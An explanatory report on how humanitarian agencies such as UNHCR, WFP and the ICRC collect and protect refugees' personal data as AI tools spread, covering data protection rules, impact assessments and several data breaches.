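# Protecting the personal data of people in humanitarian crises when AI systems use it

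## What is beneficiary data, and how does AI use it?

Humanitarian organisations provide food, cash, shelter, medical care and legal protection to people whom war, persecution or disaster has cut off from their usual means of living. The records they keep about these people to do this are called beneficiary data, and include names, family ties, locations, photographs, fingerprints, health conditions, payments and complaints. Nearly all of it is personal data, which means information about a person who could be identified from it, alone or in combination with other information. An entry without a name is also personal data if it describes, for example, the only household of seven with a blind grandfather in a particular block of a camp.

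Two United Nations bodies keep very large registers of this kind. The UN refugee agency, UNHCR, registers refugees and asylum seekers, often together with the host country. The World Food Programme (WFP) hands out food and cash and keeps its own lists of recipients. Both work with non-governmental organisations (NGOs), host governments, banks, mobile phone operators and software companies, and one family's details usually pass through several of these organisations.

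### From the border to the case file

In an invented example, Mariam crosses from Sudan into Chad with her elderly father and three children. Caribou's *User Journey Through Humanitarian Identification Systems* describes the steps she goes through. The brief covers existing procedures, which are routine, then adds what it calls informed speculation about AI. Many of the AI uses it describes are still only possibilities.

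Data collection starts with registration. When many people arrive at once, staff first note which households travel together, which is enough to organise transport and a first distribution. They interview people later. An NGO may want little more than the family's names, while a UN agency asks people who seek refugee status for much more. Mariam gives names, family ties and place of origin, and shows identity papers if she still has any, though she can register without them. UNHCR enters the answers in proGres, its registration database. The host government may take part or keep its own register, and UNHCR is helping countries including Chad to strengthen their national systems.

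People who receive food aid may be registered a second time, in SCOPE, WFP's platform for beneficiary records and payments. A WFP leaflet lists what SCOPE may store: name, age, gender, household size, location, photographs, fingerprints and iris scans. According to a WFP fact sheet, a partner NGO typically collects this data on phones or laptops that work offline and upload it later. Mariam's details may therefore exist only on one of these devices for a few hours or days.

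In data protection law, the controller is the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data. A processor handles the data on the controller's behalf and under its instructions. If WFP decides what to ask Mariam and a local NGO types in the answers, WFP is the controller and the NGO is a processor. If the NGO later uses the same list to plan its own clinic, it becomes a controller as well.

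Some people now register themselves, for example by phone through WFP's People Portal. WFP reports that 2,015,000 people in Gaza have registered remotely and that the cost fell from 12 dollars to 50 cents per household. The web platform that People Portal is meant to replace had trouble with cloned registration pages, and a family that fills in a cloned page gives its details to whoever made it.

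Aid organisations can already use AI at this first step. Patrick Vinck and Phuong Pham co-founded KoboToolbox, a survey platform used by these organisations in crises all over the world. In *Humanitarian artificial intelligence begins before the model*, they write that it now offers automatic transcription, translation and analysis of spoken answers, and that they are also developing "smart surveyors" that detect an incomplete answer and suggest a follow-up question. They worry that such tools quietly change where somebody decides what an answer means. If the software mistranslates the name of Mariam's village, the mistake enters the record that every later step starts from.

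The next step is the identity check. Staff may scan fingerprints or irises, and the system turns each scan into a biometric template, a numerical summary that it can compare with others to find out whether Mariam is already in the database. This is called deduplication. It suits a machine-learning model, a program that learns its rules from examples. The software adjusts its numerical settings until it can separate known matches from known non-matches, then applies those settings to new pairs. In Mali, an AI deduplication project removed more than 6,400 duplicate records and saved 430,000 dollars, according to WFP's *Annual Performance Report for 2025*. These figures do not show how many of the removed records, if any, belonged to different people with similar details, who would lose their family's food because of the error.

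Being on the register does not yet entitle Mariam to assistance. WFP's *Targeting and Registration in Emergency Contexts* (2025) distinguishes registration, which collects and verifies information about people, from targeting, which selects who gets assistance. In the first weeks of a disaster, WFP often assists everyone in an area. To choose recipients when money runs short, it asks about disability, chronic illness, what the family eats and how it copes. Assessors may inspect the home and interview neighbours, who then learn something about the family. UNHCR, WFP and NGO partners all take part in these assessments, and any of them may hold the answers.

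Training a model and using it involve personal data in different ways. An organisation might train a model on a survey of several thousand households, so that it learns which visible traits go along with poverty, and then run it on Mariam's record to get a score. The score is calculated from her data, but her data shapes the model only if her household was in the survey. Training also raises the question of whether a model can later reproduce parts of the data it learned from. Vinck and Pham describe a hypothetical system that could combine safeguarding reports, survey answers and location data to give a household a risk level, with the household unaware of the label and unable to correct it. Each component of that system already exists. Plenty of automation involves no learning. For example, WFP's *Review of SCOPE In-Kind Rollout* (2025) explains that in Ethiopia SCOPE works out each household's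 ration from the standard food basket, which is a fixed calculation.

Payments involve companies as well as aid agencies. SCOPE can send instructions to a bank or another payment provider, or WFP can issue its own card, which a shopkeeper reads with a device that WFP supplies. By 2020 people had used 3.2 million of these cards, of which 58.4% relied on a fingerprint and 32.5% on a PIN. In Iraq in 2023 a UNHCR operation handed out phones made by the company IrisGuard, which check the holder's iris before releasing cash. In Nigeria the Ministry of Humanitarian Affairs coordinates a programme with WFP for more than 750,000 displaced people, and Biometric Update's *WFP supports digital wallet, biometric IDV program to reach 750k Nigerians* describes it as a digital wallet with a biometric check. A payment can therefore leave traces with the agency, the payment provider, the hardware supplier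 and the state.

Fraud detection is the obvious use of AI at this point. In 2025 WFP worked on models to detect irregularities in aid delivery. Caribou describes another technique, which maps links between people, phones and accounts and flags identities that share a device. But a family with a single phone, or a neighbour who collects money for three widows, would produce the same pattern.

Suppose the payment fails and Mariam complains, at a help desk or by phone. This creates another record, which contains her contact details and often names someone she accuses. According to WFP's *Reporting on Critical Corporate Initiatives*, 28 WFP country offices used the standard complaint system by the end of 2025, almost twice as many as a year earlier. Fourteen had a case-management tool that links complaints to monitoring data. A language model could translate, summarise and sort these complaints.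 Language models, such as the one behind ChatGPT, are machine-learning models that have learned from enormous amounts of text to predict what comes next, which enables them to write, translate and answer questions. If the aid worker pastes Mariam's complaint into a commercial chatbot, the company that runs it will also hold her data.

All of this goes into a case file, which stays open as long as she is displaced. Staff add births, deaths, marriages, new addresses and medical papers, and renew her fingerprints if they stop matching. Caribou suggests that AI could flag unusual updates for a person to review, such as several reported deaths in the same family. In a war, those reports may be true. An AI agent, a system that takes actions through tools, could open the file itself to look something up or send a message.

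### How many people the registers cover

Conflict, violence and persecution had displaced 117.8 million people by the end of 2025, according to UNHCR figures reported in ABC News' *Nearly 118 million people were displaced by conflict, persecution last year* (2026). UNHCR's *Access to territory, registration and documentation* (2026) reports that 86% of refugees and asylum seekers across 105 countries were individually registered, down from 91% in 2024. UNHCR supported 1.9 million new individual registrations in 2025, compared with 2.7 million the year before. Registrations fell because funding shortfalls cut capacity by almost half, even though large numbers of people were still arriving. UNHCR also lost much of its ability to check that existing entries were correct and up to date. Chad had individually registered 75% of its refugees by the end of the year, so a real refugee in Mariam's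 position would have had about a one in four chance of not being individually registered.

WFP assisted 120.9 million people in 80 countries in 2025, according to its *2020-2025 Key Figures Trends*. Not all of them have an entry in SCOPE, and the best public count of the identities it holds dates from 2020. WFP's *Internal Audit of SCOPE* (2021) found almost 63.8 million identities, from 68 countries, in the system at the end of November 2020. WFP was actively managing 20.2 million of them. The other 43.6 million or so, about two in three, remained in the live system without active management. The audit also found that poor preparation in country offices had led to poor-quality data, and that users could switch off built-in controls that got in the way of a programme.

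After allegations in 2023 that food aid in Ethiopia was not reaching the intended people, WFP extended SCOPE from cash to sacks of food. By mid-2025 it had finished the roll-out in Ethiopia and was working on it in 17 more countries. Data staff extracted more than 50 million records for ten country offices during 2025. One person can have many records, but the number gives an idea of how much data a model or an agent could reach through one tool.

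### Why the same record is more dangerous here

A shop's customer database also holds names, addresses and purchase records. If thieves copy it, customers face fraud and nuisance, but they can replace a bank card, change shops or sue.

Mariam's record shows which village she fled, who her relatives are and where she sleeps now, so it can help someone find her. An armed group, the government she ran from or a violent husband may be looking for her. Sometimes a party with an interest in the list controls the area where the aid agency works. WFP tells its staff to watch for interference by conflict parties, including host governments, which may manipulate beneficiary lists. *Surveilled, targeted, and now hacked* (Fatafta, Coppi and Khan), a statement that civil society groups issued after a 2026 cyberattack on WFP, describes Palestinians in Gaza as already under surveillance and attack when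 hackers reached the agency's data.

She also cannot realistically say no. Agencies ask for consent, and for some assessments a signature, but consent means little when the alternative is to go without food. Caribou acknowledges this and cites earlier research that called informed consent "largely aspirational, seldom meaningful, and frequently problematic". A shopper who dislikes a loyalty card can shop without one, but refugees in the Kakuma camp in Kenya, who repeatedly complained that scanners failed to recognise them and delayed their cash, had no alternative.

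If beneficiaries' data is leaked or misused, they may have no court to turn to. Aid agencies often work where the state has collapsed or is itself the threat, and UN agencies are not bound by most national data protection law. Beneficiaries also cannot undo the damage themselves, because they cannot change their fingerprints or the village they came from.

AI makes old records easier to use. Paper lists, and databases that only trained staff could search, gave some protection because they were inconvenient to use. Vinck and Pham point out that AI can quickly process large volumes of data, link them to other sources and build profiles that nobody had in mind when the data were collected. Their concern is with aid organisations, but AI would also make the records easier to use for anyone who stole a copy.

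### What aid workers already do with AI

The best figures on humanitarians' everyday use of AI come from two surveys by the Humanitarian Leadership Academy, which trains aid workers, and Data Friendly Space, a non-profit. The first, in May and June 2025, drew 2,539 responses from 144 countries and territories; 93% of respondents had used AI tools and 22% said their organisation had a formal AI policy. The second, in January 2026, drew 1,729 responses. The Humanitarian Leadership Academy's *How are humanitarians using artificial intelligence?* (2026) reports that 75% of these respondents used AI daily or weekly, 68% used commercial tools such as ChatGPT or Copilot, 30% used AI agents, and 23% worked under a formal AI policy.

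Respondents chose whether to take part, and people who care about AI are more likely to fill in a questionnaire about it, so 75% is probably too high for the sector as a whole. Nearly half of the 2026 responses came from sub-Saharan Africa and only 2.4% from Western Europe. A change of a few percentage points between the surveys may reflect who answered rather than a change in behaviour.

The figure for agents needs extra care. The briefing defines agents as technology that takes actions on a user's behalf, whereas Parkinson (2026), who co-leads the research, calls them "custom-built" in *How are humanitarians using AI in 2026?*. A respondent who had only given a chatbot some standing instructions could have said yes under the second description. The 2025 survey did not record agents, so there is no earlier figure for comparison. The briefing does not report how many respondents put beneficiary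 data into these tools. The most common uses are writing, research, summarising and translation, which are harmless with a public report but disclose personal data when the text is an interview transcript.

Among UN agencies, 39% of respondents reported a formal AI policy, compared with 31% among international NGOs and 13% among local organisations, even though local organisations had the highest daily use of AI. Some respondents may not know about a policy that exists, but a policy doesn't protect people's records if staff don't know about it. Local organisations also do much of the work on the ground. Local and national groups received 59% of the money that WFP passed to its partners in 2025, so the person who types Mariam's answers into a phone may well work for one of them.

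## Which data protection rules apply, and who is bound by them?

Suppose the worker who types Mariam's answers into a phone belongs to a Chadian NGO that distributes food for WFP. Chad's laws apply to the NGO but not to WFP, which follows its own rules. UNHCR follows another set. If a German NGO runs the clinic next door, European law applies to it too. These rules differ enormously in who can enforce them but much less in content, because almost all of them rest on the same ten or so principles.

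### The principles, with field examples

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which protects and assists people in armed conflicts, published the third edition of its *Handbook on Data Protection in Humanitarian Action* in 2024. The handbook's chapter *Basic Principles of Data Protection* explains each principle, often with a short field case.

Processing, which means anything an organisation does with personal data from collection to deletion, must be fair and lawful. To be lawful, it needs a recognised reason, called a legal basis. After a flood, an agency may register survivors because they would otherwise lack water and medicine. That reason does not cover using their photographs in a fundraising appeal.

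Purpose limitation means that an organisation states its purpose when it collects data and uses the data only for that purpose or a compatible one. Staff who collected names to hand out food and shelter may also use them to plan medical care for the same people, but may not use them to plan next year's budget unless they first reduce the names to totals or make them anonymous. Whether a new use is compatible depends on how closely it relates to the old one, what people expected when they gave the data, how sensitive the data are, what the new use could do to people, and what safeguards exist. The ICRC interprets expectations broadly, since someone who gives details to get one kind of help may well hope for others. But a new use can be incompatible if it brings new risks, even when its aim is humanitarian. For example, if a family gives details so that the ICRC can look for a missing son,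 passing those details to the authorities with a request to investigate his disappearance could put the family in danger.

Data minimisation is probably the rule that aid workers break most easily, because it is easy to add another question to a questionnaire. Some needs assessments have several hundred fields, many of which nobody ever uses. In the first days of an emergency, an agency may collect more data than it is sure it needs, because staff may not be able to reach the same people again, but it has to cut the data back later.

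Agencies should keep personal data only as long as they need it for its purpose. An agency might collect health data because damaged latrines could cause an outbreak. If repairs prevent the outbreak, it may have to delete that data. Each type of data should have a fixed storage period, such as three months or a year, with a review at the end. Deletion has to include every copy, including those that partners hold. Such reviews should catch cases like the roughly 43.6 million identities that were in SCOPE without active management in 2020.

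Accuracy matters most when a mistake can deprive someone of aid. If Mariam's record still lists two children because nobody added the third, the family gets too little food. How often staff check records should depend on how much harm an error could do and on whether they can safely reach people.

Security in the field often depends on ordinary habits. Staff delete the list from a registration phone once they have uploaded it. The agency keeps a register of who can open each database and has a plan to move or destroy the files in an emergency, for example if fighting gets close.

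Transparency requires telling people who holds their data, why, and who else will see it. If explaining this to each person in a queue would delay food distribution, staff can use posters or the radio and give individual explanations later.

People also have the right to see their records, correct them, have them deleted and object to their use. Correcting the spelling of a name should require little or no proof, but changing a legal identity may require more. These rights have limits. For example, an agency may keep a witness's statement about abuses if it suspects that someone is forcing the witness to request its deletion.

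Transfers need a legal basis and a purpose like any other processing, and the recipient has to protect the data properly. Letting someone in another country open a file counts as a transfer, even if nobody sends it. In one ICRC case, an international organisation shares its list with a local NGO, whose IT contractor maintains the server. All three bodies process the data, and contracts have to pass the data protection duties from each body to the next. UNHCR's *Data Protection Agreement* is a standard form for the first of these contracts.

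Accountability means being able to prove that the data protection rules were followed. For example, an agency that destroys a distribution list should keep a record of when and how it did so.

All ten principles protect identifiable people, but information about a group can be just as dangerous, even if it identifies no one. In another of the ICRC's cases, an organisation reveals how many people are fleeing an area and publishes aerial images, and an armed group uses this information to find and attack them.

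### Why consent rarely works, and what replaces it

UNHCR's *General Policy on Personal Data Protection and Privacy* (2022) defines consent as a "freely given, specific, informed and clear indication of an agreement". Mariam's consent is not freely given, because refusing would mean going without food. It is probably not informed either, because few people can judge the risks of a system that spans several companies and countries. Some agencies have made the problem worse by taking a fingerprint as a signature, which creates a biometric record just to document consent. In 2021, there was a public dispute over what Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh had agreed to when they registered.

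For most work with beneficiary data, an honest organisation will therefore use a different legal basis. One is vital interest, which applies when someone's life, health, dignity or safety depends on the processing, as in providing emergency food, treating an unconscious patient or tracing a missing person. Another is public interest, which covers tasks that states have given an organisation by law or treaty, such as UNHCR's mandate to protect refugees. An NGO without such a mandate will more often rely on legitimate interest, which allows it to process data for its own proper aims unless people's rights outweigh them.

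Legitimate interest is by far the most flexible legal basis. CartONG's *Legal bases for Data processing*, a guide for NGOs, gives examples ranging from fraud prevention to marketing and makes clear that the list is not exhaustive. The ICRC Handbook also includes making an organisation's work more effective and efficient, an aim that fits almost every AI product an aid agency might buy. The main limit is that the processing must be necessary for the aim, not just convenient.

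If the agency stops relying on Mariam's consent, the agency, not Mariam, is responsible for assessing the risks. It still has to tell her what it is doing, give her a chance to object, and follow all the other principles.

When consent is the legal basis, *Basic Principles of Data Protection* recommends telling people many things, including the logic of any automated decision. For the other bases, the recommended minimum is only who is responsible, what the purpose is, whom to contact and who will receive the data. People can ask for more, but they have to know there is something to ask about. An agency that rightly stops claiming that people consented may therefore also explain less, even as it starts using a model to rank families. The rules of UNHCR and the UN Secretariat close part of this gap, because people should be told whether an automated decision significantly affects them, whatever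 the legal basis. But the information those rules cover does not include how the system reaches its decisions.

### Which document governs whom

Humanitarians often cite the rules as if they were one body of law, but some are binding and others are advice.

The document with the widest audience is the Data Responsibility Working Group's *Data Responsibility in Humanitarian Action* (2023), a revision of a 2021 text. The Inter-Agency Standing Committee (IASC), the forum in which UN agencies and other aid organisations coordinate, has endorsed it. Data responsibility is the sector's term for the safe, ethical and effective handling of personal and non-personal data. The guidance is meant for everyone from UN agencies to private contractors, but its principles "do not represent a compliance standard", and where they conflict with a law or an organisation's own policy, the law or policy takes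 precedence. Humanitarians in 21 countries have adopted at least one of the recommended actions, according to the Centre for Humanitarian Data, which is part of OCHA, the UN's humanitarian coordination office. The most common is an information sharing protocol, an agreement on which data are sensitive in that country and who may share them. However, the working group itself found that practice was often inconsistent within and across responses.

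OCHA turned the guidance into instructions for its own offices in 2021. The Centre for Humanitarian Data revised them in January 2025, partly to align them with the data protection policy that the United Nations (2024) issued for its Secretariat, which includes OCHA. That policy doesn't govern UNHCR or WFP, which have their own. The Secretariat, UNHCR and WFP share a 2018 framework, the UN System Chief Executives Board for Coordination's *Principles on Personal Data Protection and Privacy*.

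UNHCR's policy is mandatory for all its personnel, including volunteers and consultants, and extends to companies and partners that process data on its behalf. WFP's main rule is a 2024 Executive Director's circular, and WFP's contracts extend the duties to others. According to WFP's *Field Level Agreements Data Protection Conditions Frequently Asked Questions*, a partner NGO may collect only the data fields WFP chooses, may not use the data for its own programmes without WFP's written agreement, and must return or delete all of it when the contract ends.

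NGOs have no overarching policy of this kind, but they are bound by data protection law. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to the work of an NGO established in the EU even when the processing takes place elsewhere. Regulators can fine the NGO up to 20 million euros or 4% of annual turnover, whichever is higher. The law of the country where it works may apply too. The *Data Protection Policy* (2023) of Welthungerhilfe, a German NGO, applies the stricter standard where laws overlap.

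| Rules | Who must follow them | Data they cover | Who has the last word on a complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| IASC guidance, Data Responsibility Working Group | Nobody, but it is meant for the whole sector | Operational data, personal or not | Depends on the organisation |
| OCHA guidelines, Centre for Humanitarian Data | OCHA offices | Operational data that OCHA manages or coordinates | As for the Secretariat |
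| Secretariat policy, United Nations | The UN Secretariat, including OCHA | Personal data, and other data that could endanger people | An Under-Secretary-General |
| General policy, UNHCR | UNHCR personnel, and others working on its behalf | Personal data | The High Commissioner |
| Privacy framework, WFP | WFP, and its partners by contract | Personal data | WFP |
| GDPR | NGOs established in the EU, among others | Personal data | A court |

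UNHCR's data protection policy would no longer apply to a dataset on a fleeing population if the agency made it truly anonymous, but the UN Secretariat's policy would still cover the dataset if it could put the group at risk.

### What immunity protects and what it costs

The UN's immunities, which date from a 1946 convention, allow its agencies to operate in a country without submitting to that country's courts, police or regulators, so that no government can use its legal system to direct their work. The ICRC is not part of the UN but has similar protection through agreements with states. Both process personal data under their own rules.

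A district official might demand the food list from the Chadian NGO. According to WFP, the list belongs to WFP's archives, so it is "inviolable" even on the NGO's own laptop, and no authority may search for it or seize it. The NGO should send WFP a copy of the demand within 24 hours and hand over nothing unless WFP agrees in writing. A list that the NGO made for its own clinic has no such protection, and a court order could force the NGO to hand it over. When an agency with immunity shares data with an NGO that has none, it should therefore consider whether the NGO could resist a demand for that data.

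Immunity works only against people who respect it, so it does little for a registration clerk when a soldier demands the data. It also does not prevent an agency from choosing to share data with a government, which is how some of the most disputed transfers have happened.

The drawback is that nobody outside the organisation can enforce the rules. In August 2025 the head of Nigeria's data protection regulator visited WFP's office in Abuja. *Nigeria Data Protection Commission Partners WFP to Boost Data Privacy Compliance* (Wolfenden, 2025) describes this as a courtesy visit to "enlighten" WFP about protecting its beneficiaries' data. A Nigerian company that processed as much data could also be fined for violations.

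A refugee who believes that UNHCR has mishandled her data complains first to the staff member responsible for it. If the answer doesn't satisfy her and the matter concerns one of her data rights, she can turn to a review committee, which has at least one member from outside UNHCR. The committee makes a recommendation, and the High Commissioner, who appoints its members, decides. She can obtain information about her data, a copy of it, its correction or deletion, a halt to its processing, or a written apology. UNHCR rules out financial compensation in every case, and it can refuse a request because of its "overriding operational needs and priorities".

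WFP was still developing its data protection arrangements in 2026. In March it advertised for someone to draft the rules for a privacy board, and the advertisement, *Consultant, Privacy & Data Protection Board Policy* (2026), lists its oversight bodies among the things to design. WFP's own auditors had earlier concluded that weaknesses in data privacy and security made it harder to ensure that partners took reasonable care of beneficiaries' data.

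Immunity can also leave an NGO with conflicting obligations. If data leaks, a partner must inform WFP within 24 hours and may not tell beneficiaries or any data protection authority until WFP has agreed on the message. Yet WFP's contract terms also leave its processors subject to data protection law. A European NGO that holds the same families' details for its own clinic could have to report the leak promptly to its regulator while its contract with WFP requires it to wait.

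The case for immunity is strong where the state is the danger, since a national regulator is part of that state. But an agency can keep its files from a government without being the final judge of its own conduct. The ICRC has both immunities and an independent data protection commission that reviews individual cases. UNHCR could let its review committee make binding decisions instead of recommendations and still keep every protection it has against government demands.

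### An impact assessment, step by step

A data protection impact assessment is a written analysis, made before processing starts, of how the processing could harm people and how to reduce that harm. *Data Protection Impact Assessments (DPIAs)* (Marelli, 2024) describes eleven steps. In an invented example, an agency in Chad might follow them before using a commercial language model to transcribe, translate and sort complaints it receives by phone in several languages.

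The agency first decides whether it needs an assessment, a step UNHCR calls a threshold analysis. The UN Secretariat would always need one, because its policy requires an assessment whenever AI processes the data. The agency then picks a team, which should include the data protection officer and people from the legal and IT departments. The most useful member may be someone from the help desk, who knows that callers name their neighbours and that some women call from their husband's phone.

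Next the team describes the project and maps where the data go. The recording goes to the company's servers, perhaps in another country, which return a labelled summary to the case-management tool. At each step the team writes down what the system stores, who can open it and when it is deleted. This may reveal practices that nobody chose, such as the company keeping recordings for a month. The team then consults the people with a stake in the system, ideally including some who have made complaints.

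To identify risks, Marelli suggests a spreadsheet that lists the data protection principles, the threats to them and the weak points a threat could exploit. A risk requires both a threat and a weak point. Suppose a caller reports that a distribution worker demands bribes. If the worker wants to know who complained (a threat) and everyone in the office can read the call summaries (a weak point), the caller could get hurt.

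The team rates each risk by severity and likelihood. Likelihood is hard to estimate because few organisations document incidents in emergencies, and a team can easily treat an unknown likelihood as a low one. Marelli recommends that the team instead treat a risk as high if the harm could be severe and nobody can estimate its likelihood. This rule could block everything, since someone can always imagine a severe harm. Marelli answers that the team needn't examine every hypothetical risk in depth, but this still leaves a lot to the team's judgement.

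The agency could run the model on its own server, let only a small team see accusations against staff, and have a person check the complaints that the model marks as minor. If it wants to share the results with a donor, it can use statistical disclosure control, a set of methods for making it harder to recognise people in a dataset. One common measure is k-anonymity. With k = 5, every combination of traits in the table, such as age, sex and camp block, matches at least five records. The household of seven with a blind grandfather would fail that test, so staff would make the details less specific, for instance by replacing ages with age brackets, and then check whether the table is still useful. This helps with the donor report but not with the complaints the model reads, because those are in the callers' own words and have no columns to edit in this way.

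The team writes its recommendations, and the agency carries them out and ideally publishes at least a summary. An expert reviews the result. The team reopens the assessment if something important changes, such as the company replacing the model or the fraud department asking for access to the sorted complaints.

An assessment is of little use unless it can lead to a decision not to go ahead. Privacy International's *Data Impact Assessments* (2020) recommends redesigning or cancelling an activity when its foreseeable risks outweigh its benefits, and the Secretariat's policy allows a decision not to process the data. The head of the office concerned usually makes that decision, and may want the system. Consulting the UN's chief data protection officer is optional. UN bodies also have separate principles for AI, but these don't replace the assessment.

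### Where AI strains the principles first

Purpose limitation is the first rule that a new AI use puts in question, because the use usually relies on data that an organisation already holds for another reason. WFP asks what Mariam's family eats to decide whether to help them. If it later wanted to train a model on her answers and thousands of others, to predict which households will sell part of their rations, it would have to apply the compatibility test again. The two uses are linked because both concern food aid. But Mariam expected her answers to help her get food, and the model could lead to another family losing theirs. Under the ICRC's test, this new risk should normally rule the use out unless strong safeguards remove it.

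UNHCR's policy lists statistical research among the compatible purposes. An agency could reasonably rely on this exception to study why families sell food, but it shouldn't use it to decide which families to investigate, even though training a model is statistics. Research is usually treated leniently because it produces totals and averages that don't affect anyone in particular, whereas a score is applied to one household and influences what happens to it.

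General-purpose tools raise a different problem, because a purpose has to be narrow to exclude any use. During the Covid-19 pandemic, one design for contact-tracing apps was meant only to warn people who had been close to an infected person. Phones exchanged random numbers and did the matching themselves, so the central server held almost nothing that anyone could misuse. Germany's Luca system was meant to give health authorities the names and phone numbers of people who had visited places where someone was infectious. Police also used the data, despite some protections. An assistant that can answer any question about a case file is much closer to Luca, and its designers can't build in a limit on its use until someone defines one.

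AI also makes data minimisation harder to follow. An aid worker may have no use for 300 unused survey fields, but a model could use any of them as predictors, and the quickest way to find out which ones matter is to keep them all. Accuracy is harder to maintain too, because a model's guess can look just like something Mariam said once it is in the record.

The rules on automated decisions are easy to get around, although they seem made for this situation. UNHCR bars automated decisions that seriously harm a person's interests unless the person consents, a contract with them makes the decision necessary, or a rule authorises it, including a rule that UNHCR itself adopts. UNHCR also defines automated decisions as those that no human reviews, so the restriction does not apply when an officer approves each score, even if the officer approves 400 in an afternoon.

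## What happened when beneficiary data was hacked or leaked?

An agency can harm Mariam by making a bad decision with her file, but someone who copies the file can also harm her without the agency deciding anything. Data protection law calls this a breach, a term that also covers accidents such as emailing the file to the wrong address.

Intruders have broken into databases of WFP, the ICRC and the Norwegian Refugee Council, and a British official emailed a spreadsheet that held far more names than the official realised. None of these four security failures is known to have involved AI. In a fifth case, a child-protection worker in Australia put a family's details into ChatGPT.

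### WFP in Gaza, May 2026

On 14 May 2026 intruders got into the self-registration application that WFP uses in Gaza and reached the records of some 600,000 households, including names, identity numbers, mobile numbers and locations. Goldberg and Loy, who first reported the breach in The New Humanitarian's *Data of 600,000 Gaza households exposed in WFP cyber-attack* (2026), think it may be the largest known breach of beneficiary data. More than two million people have registered for food and cash through the application. If that figure counts individuals and the 600,000 are their households, households average three to four members, and the intruders probably reached most of the register.

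WFP has not said how the intruders got in. It told reporters that it had detected the intrusion "recently", shut down the platform and contained the damage, and that SCOPE was not affected. Antoniuk's *UN food agency investigates breach exposing data of Gaza aid recipients* reported in early June that WFP had not publicly identified the intruders.

An anonymous whistleblower gave Goldberg and Loy a fuller but unconfirmed account. The whistleblower said that two days before the intrusion, an outside expert, whose identity the whistleblower did not know, warned WFP about weaknesses in the application. The warning came through the beneficiary feedback mechanism, which takes questions and complaints from people who receive aid. WFP's Palestine team passed it on to headquarters in Rome, where the cybersecurity team assured them that it had dealt with the problem. The intrusion happened that same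 day, and WFP noticed it a day or two later. WFP said it could not answer specific questions about the timeline, apart from the date of the breach.

If the whistleblower is right, WFP knew of a weakness and wrongly believed it had fixed it. But the expert may have found a different weakness from the one the intruders used, or the repair may have come a few hours too late, and either would reflect less badly on WFP. *The World Food Programme Must Ensure the Protection of the Palestinian Data* (2026), a statement by the Palestinian digital rights group 7amleh, says that WFP's own staff had flagged the weakness. According to the whistleblower, they only passed on someone else's warning.

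WFP told families about the intrusion in a Telegram message on 31 May, 17 days after it happened. In that message or a second one on 2 June, it also told them that aid would continue, that they did not need to register again, and that they should be wary of anyone who claimed to represent WFP and asked for information or payment. The warning was sensible because WFP already knew that people had cloned its registration pages, and anyone with the exposed records could send each family a link to a cloned page in a message that included the right name and identity number.

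In June, Skau told the member states overseeing WFP that the attack was "being managed as well as it can be" (*Opening remarks by the Acting Executive Director*, 2026). WFP restarted the application in late July, after about ten weeks. *WFP restarts Gaza aid registration app, but cyber-attack questions linger* (Loy, 2026) reported that WFP had told its partners about security improvements. Aid workers, donors and rights groups complained that WFP was still saying very little about the weaknesses behind the attack or the danger to families.

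7amleh has called for an independent investigation with Palestinian participation. Fatafta and colleagues want donors to require outside security audits of the agencies they fund in Gaza. The second proposal looks more promising because no regulator can compel WFP to act, but donors can attach conditions to their money.

Nobody has publicly traced an injury or a death to the breach, and WFP said it was unaware of any misuse, according to Fatafta and colleagues. This is weak reassurance, because if an armed party used the records to find someone, that person's family would have no way of knowing which information had been used.

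How much the records would help such a party depends on what it already knows. Israel controls the Palestinian population registry, so it would learn little from identity numbers alone. Current phone numbers and locations are harder to get in a territory where most people have had to move several times. Antoniuk says the location details included the neighbourhood, and 7amleh has asked WFP exactly what "location data" means. A neighbourhood would narrow a search only a little, whereas map coordinates could lead to a particular tent. The breach came while Israel was demanding aid workers' personal data as a condition of access, which made people in Gaza more afraid of what might happen to the records.

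### The Red Cross family-tracing service, 2022

In January 2022 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) announced that hackers had broken into servers used to find people who have lost touch with their relatives through war, disaster or migration. The servers held names, locations and contact details of more than 515,000 people, including missing people, their families and detainees. At least 60 national Red Cross and Red Crescent societies had collected the data.

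In an unusually frank public account, the ICRC said the attackers got in on 9 November 2021 through a critical flaw in one of the programs that checked logins. The program's maker had released a patch to fix the flaw in September, but the ICRC, which installs tens of thousands of patches a year, had not yet installed this one. The attackers then installed tools that let them pose as legitimate users or administrators. The ICRC had encrypted the data, but this did not help, because a system has to decrypt records for anyone logged in as an authorised user. Antivirus software blocked some of the attackers' files, but they had written most of the others to get past it. They designed some of their code to run only on the targeted servers.

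The ICRC discovered the intrusion because it was installing better monitoring software as part of a planned upgrade. On 18 January 2022 it established that the intruders, who had been inside its systems for 70 days, had been able to reach the data. The ICRC noticed the breach sooner than the 212 days it cited as the average for large companies, but it had left a critical flaw unpatched for about nine weeks after a fix was available. Aaron Martin, a researcher who advises aid organisations on digital systems, told Goldberg and Loy that data protection in the aid sector generally lags behind the private sector.

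The ICRC made the breach public a day later. Telling the people affected took much longer, because the ICRC and the national societies had to reach them by phone, letter, public announcement and, in some remote communities, in person. They began with the people at greatest risk. Some people in the database were missing, so nobody could tell them.

The ICRC took the servers offline, and the national societies kept a minimal service running, partly with simple spreadsheets. The shutdown also did harm, because the service had been reuniting an average of 12 people a day with their families. The ICRC added two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password, and better threat detection. It also required penetration tests, in which outside experts try to break in, before any of the systems went back into use.

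The ICRC assumed that the attackers had copied the data. It found no sign that they had deleted, published or sold any of it. It received no ransom demand and could not say who the attackers were.

### The Norwegian Refugee Council, 2023

A year later the Norwegian Refugee Council, a large NGO that works with displaced people, said that a cyber-attack had hit a database of thousands of participants in its projects in one country. Far less is public about this breach than about the ICRC's. It was much smaller, but not necessarily less dangerous. An armed group looking for people in that country could use the list as it is, but would have to pick them out of the ICRC's worldwide files.

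Norway applies the GDPR, so the Norwegian Refugee Council, unlike WFP and the ICRC, has to report a serious breach to a national regulator.

### The British list of Afghan applicants

After the Taliban took power in August 2021, thousands of Afghans who had worked with British forces applied to move to the United Kingdom, and the Ministry of Defence kept a list of them. This was government rather than humanitarian data, but the people on the list had the same reason to fear being found as many refugees do.

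In February 2022 an official emailed a spreadsheet from the list outside the government's authorised systems, believing it contained about 150 names. It held the details of nearly 19,000 applicants and, in some cases, information about their relatives. The ministry did not notice until August 2023, when someone posted part of the list on Facebook. It then obtained a court order that banned the press from reporting the leak or the order itself. The applicants found out on 15 July 2025, when a judge lifted the order.

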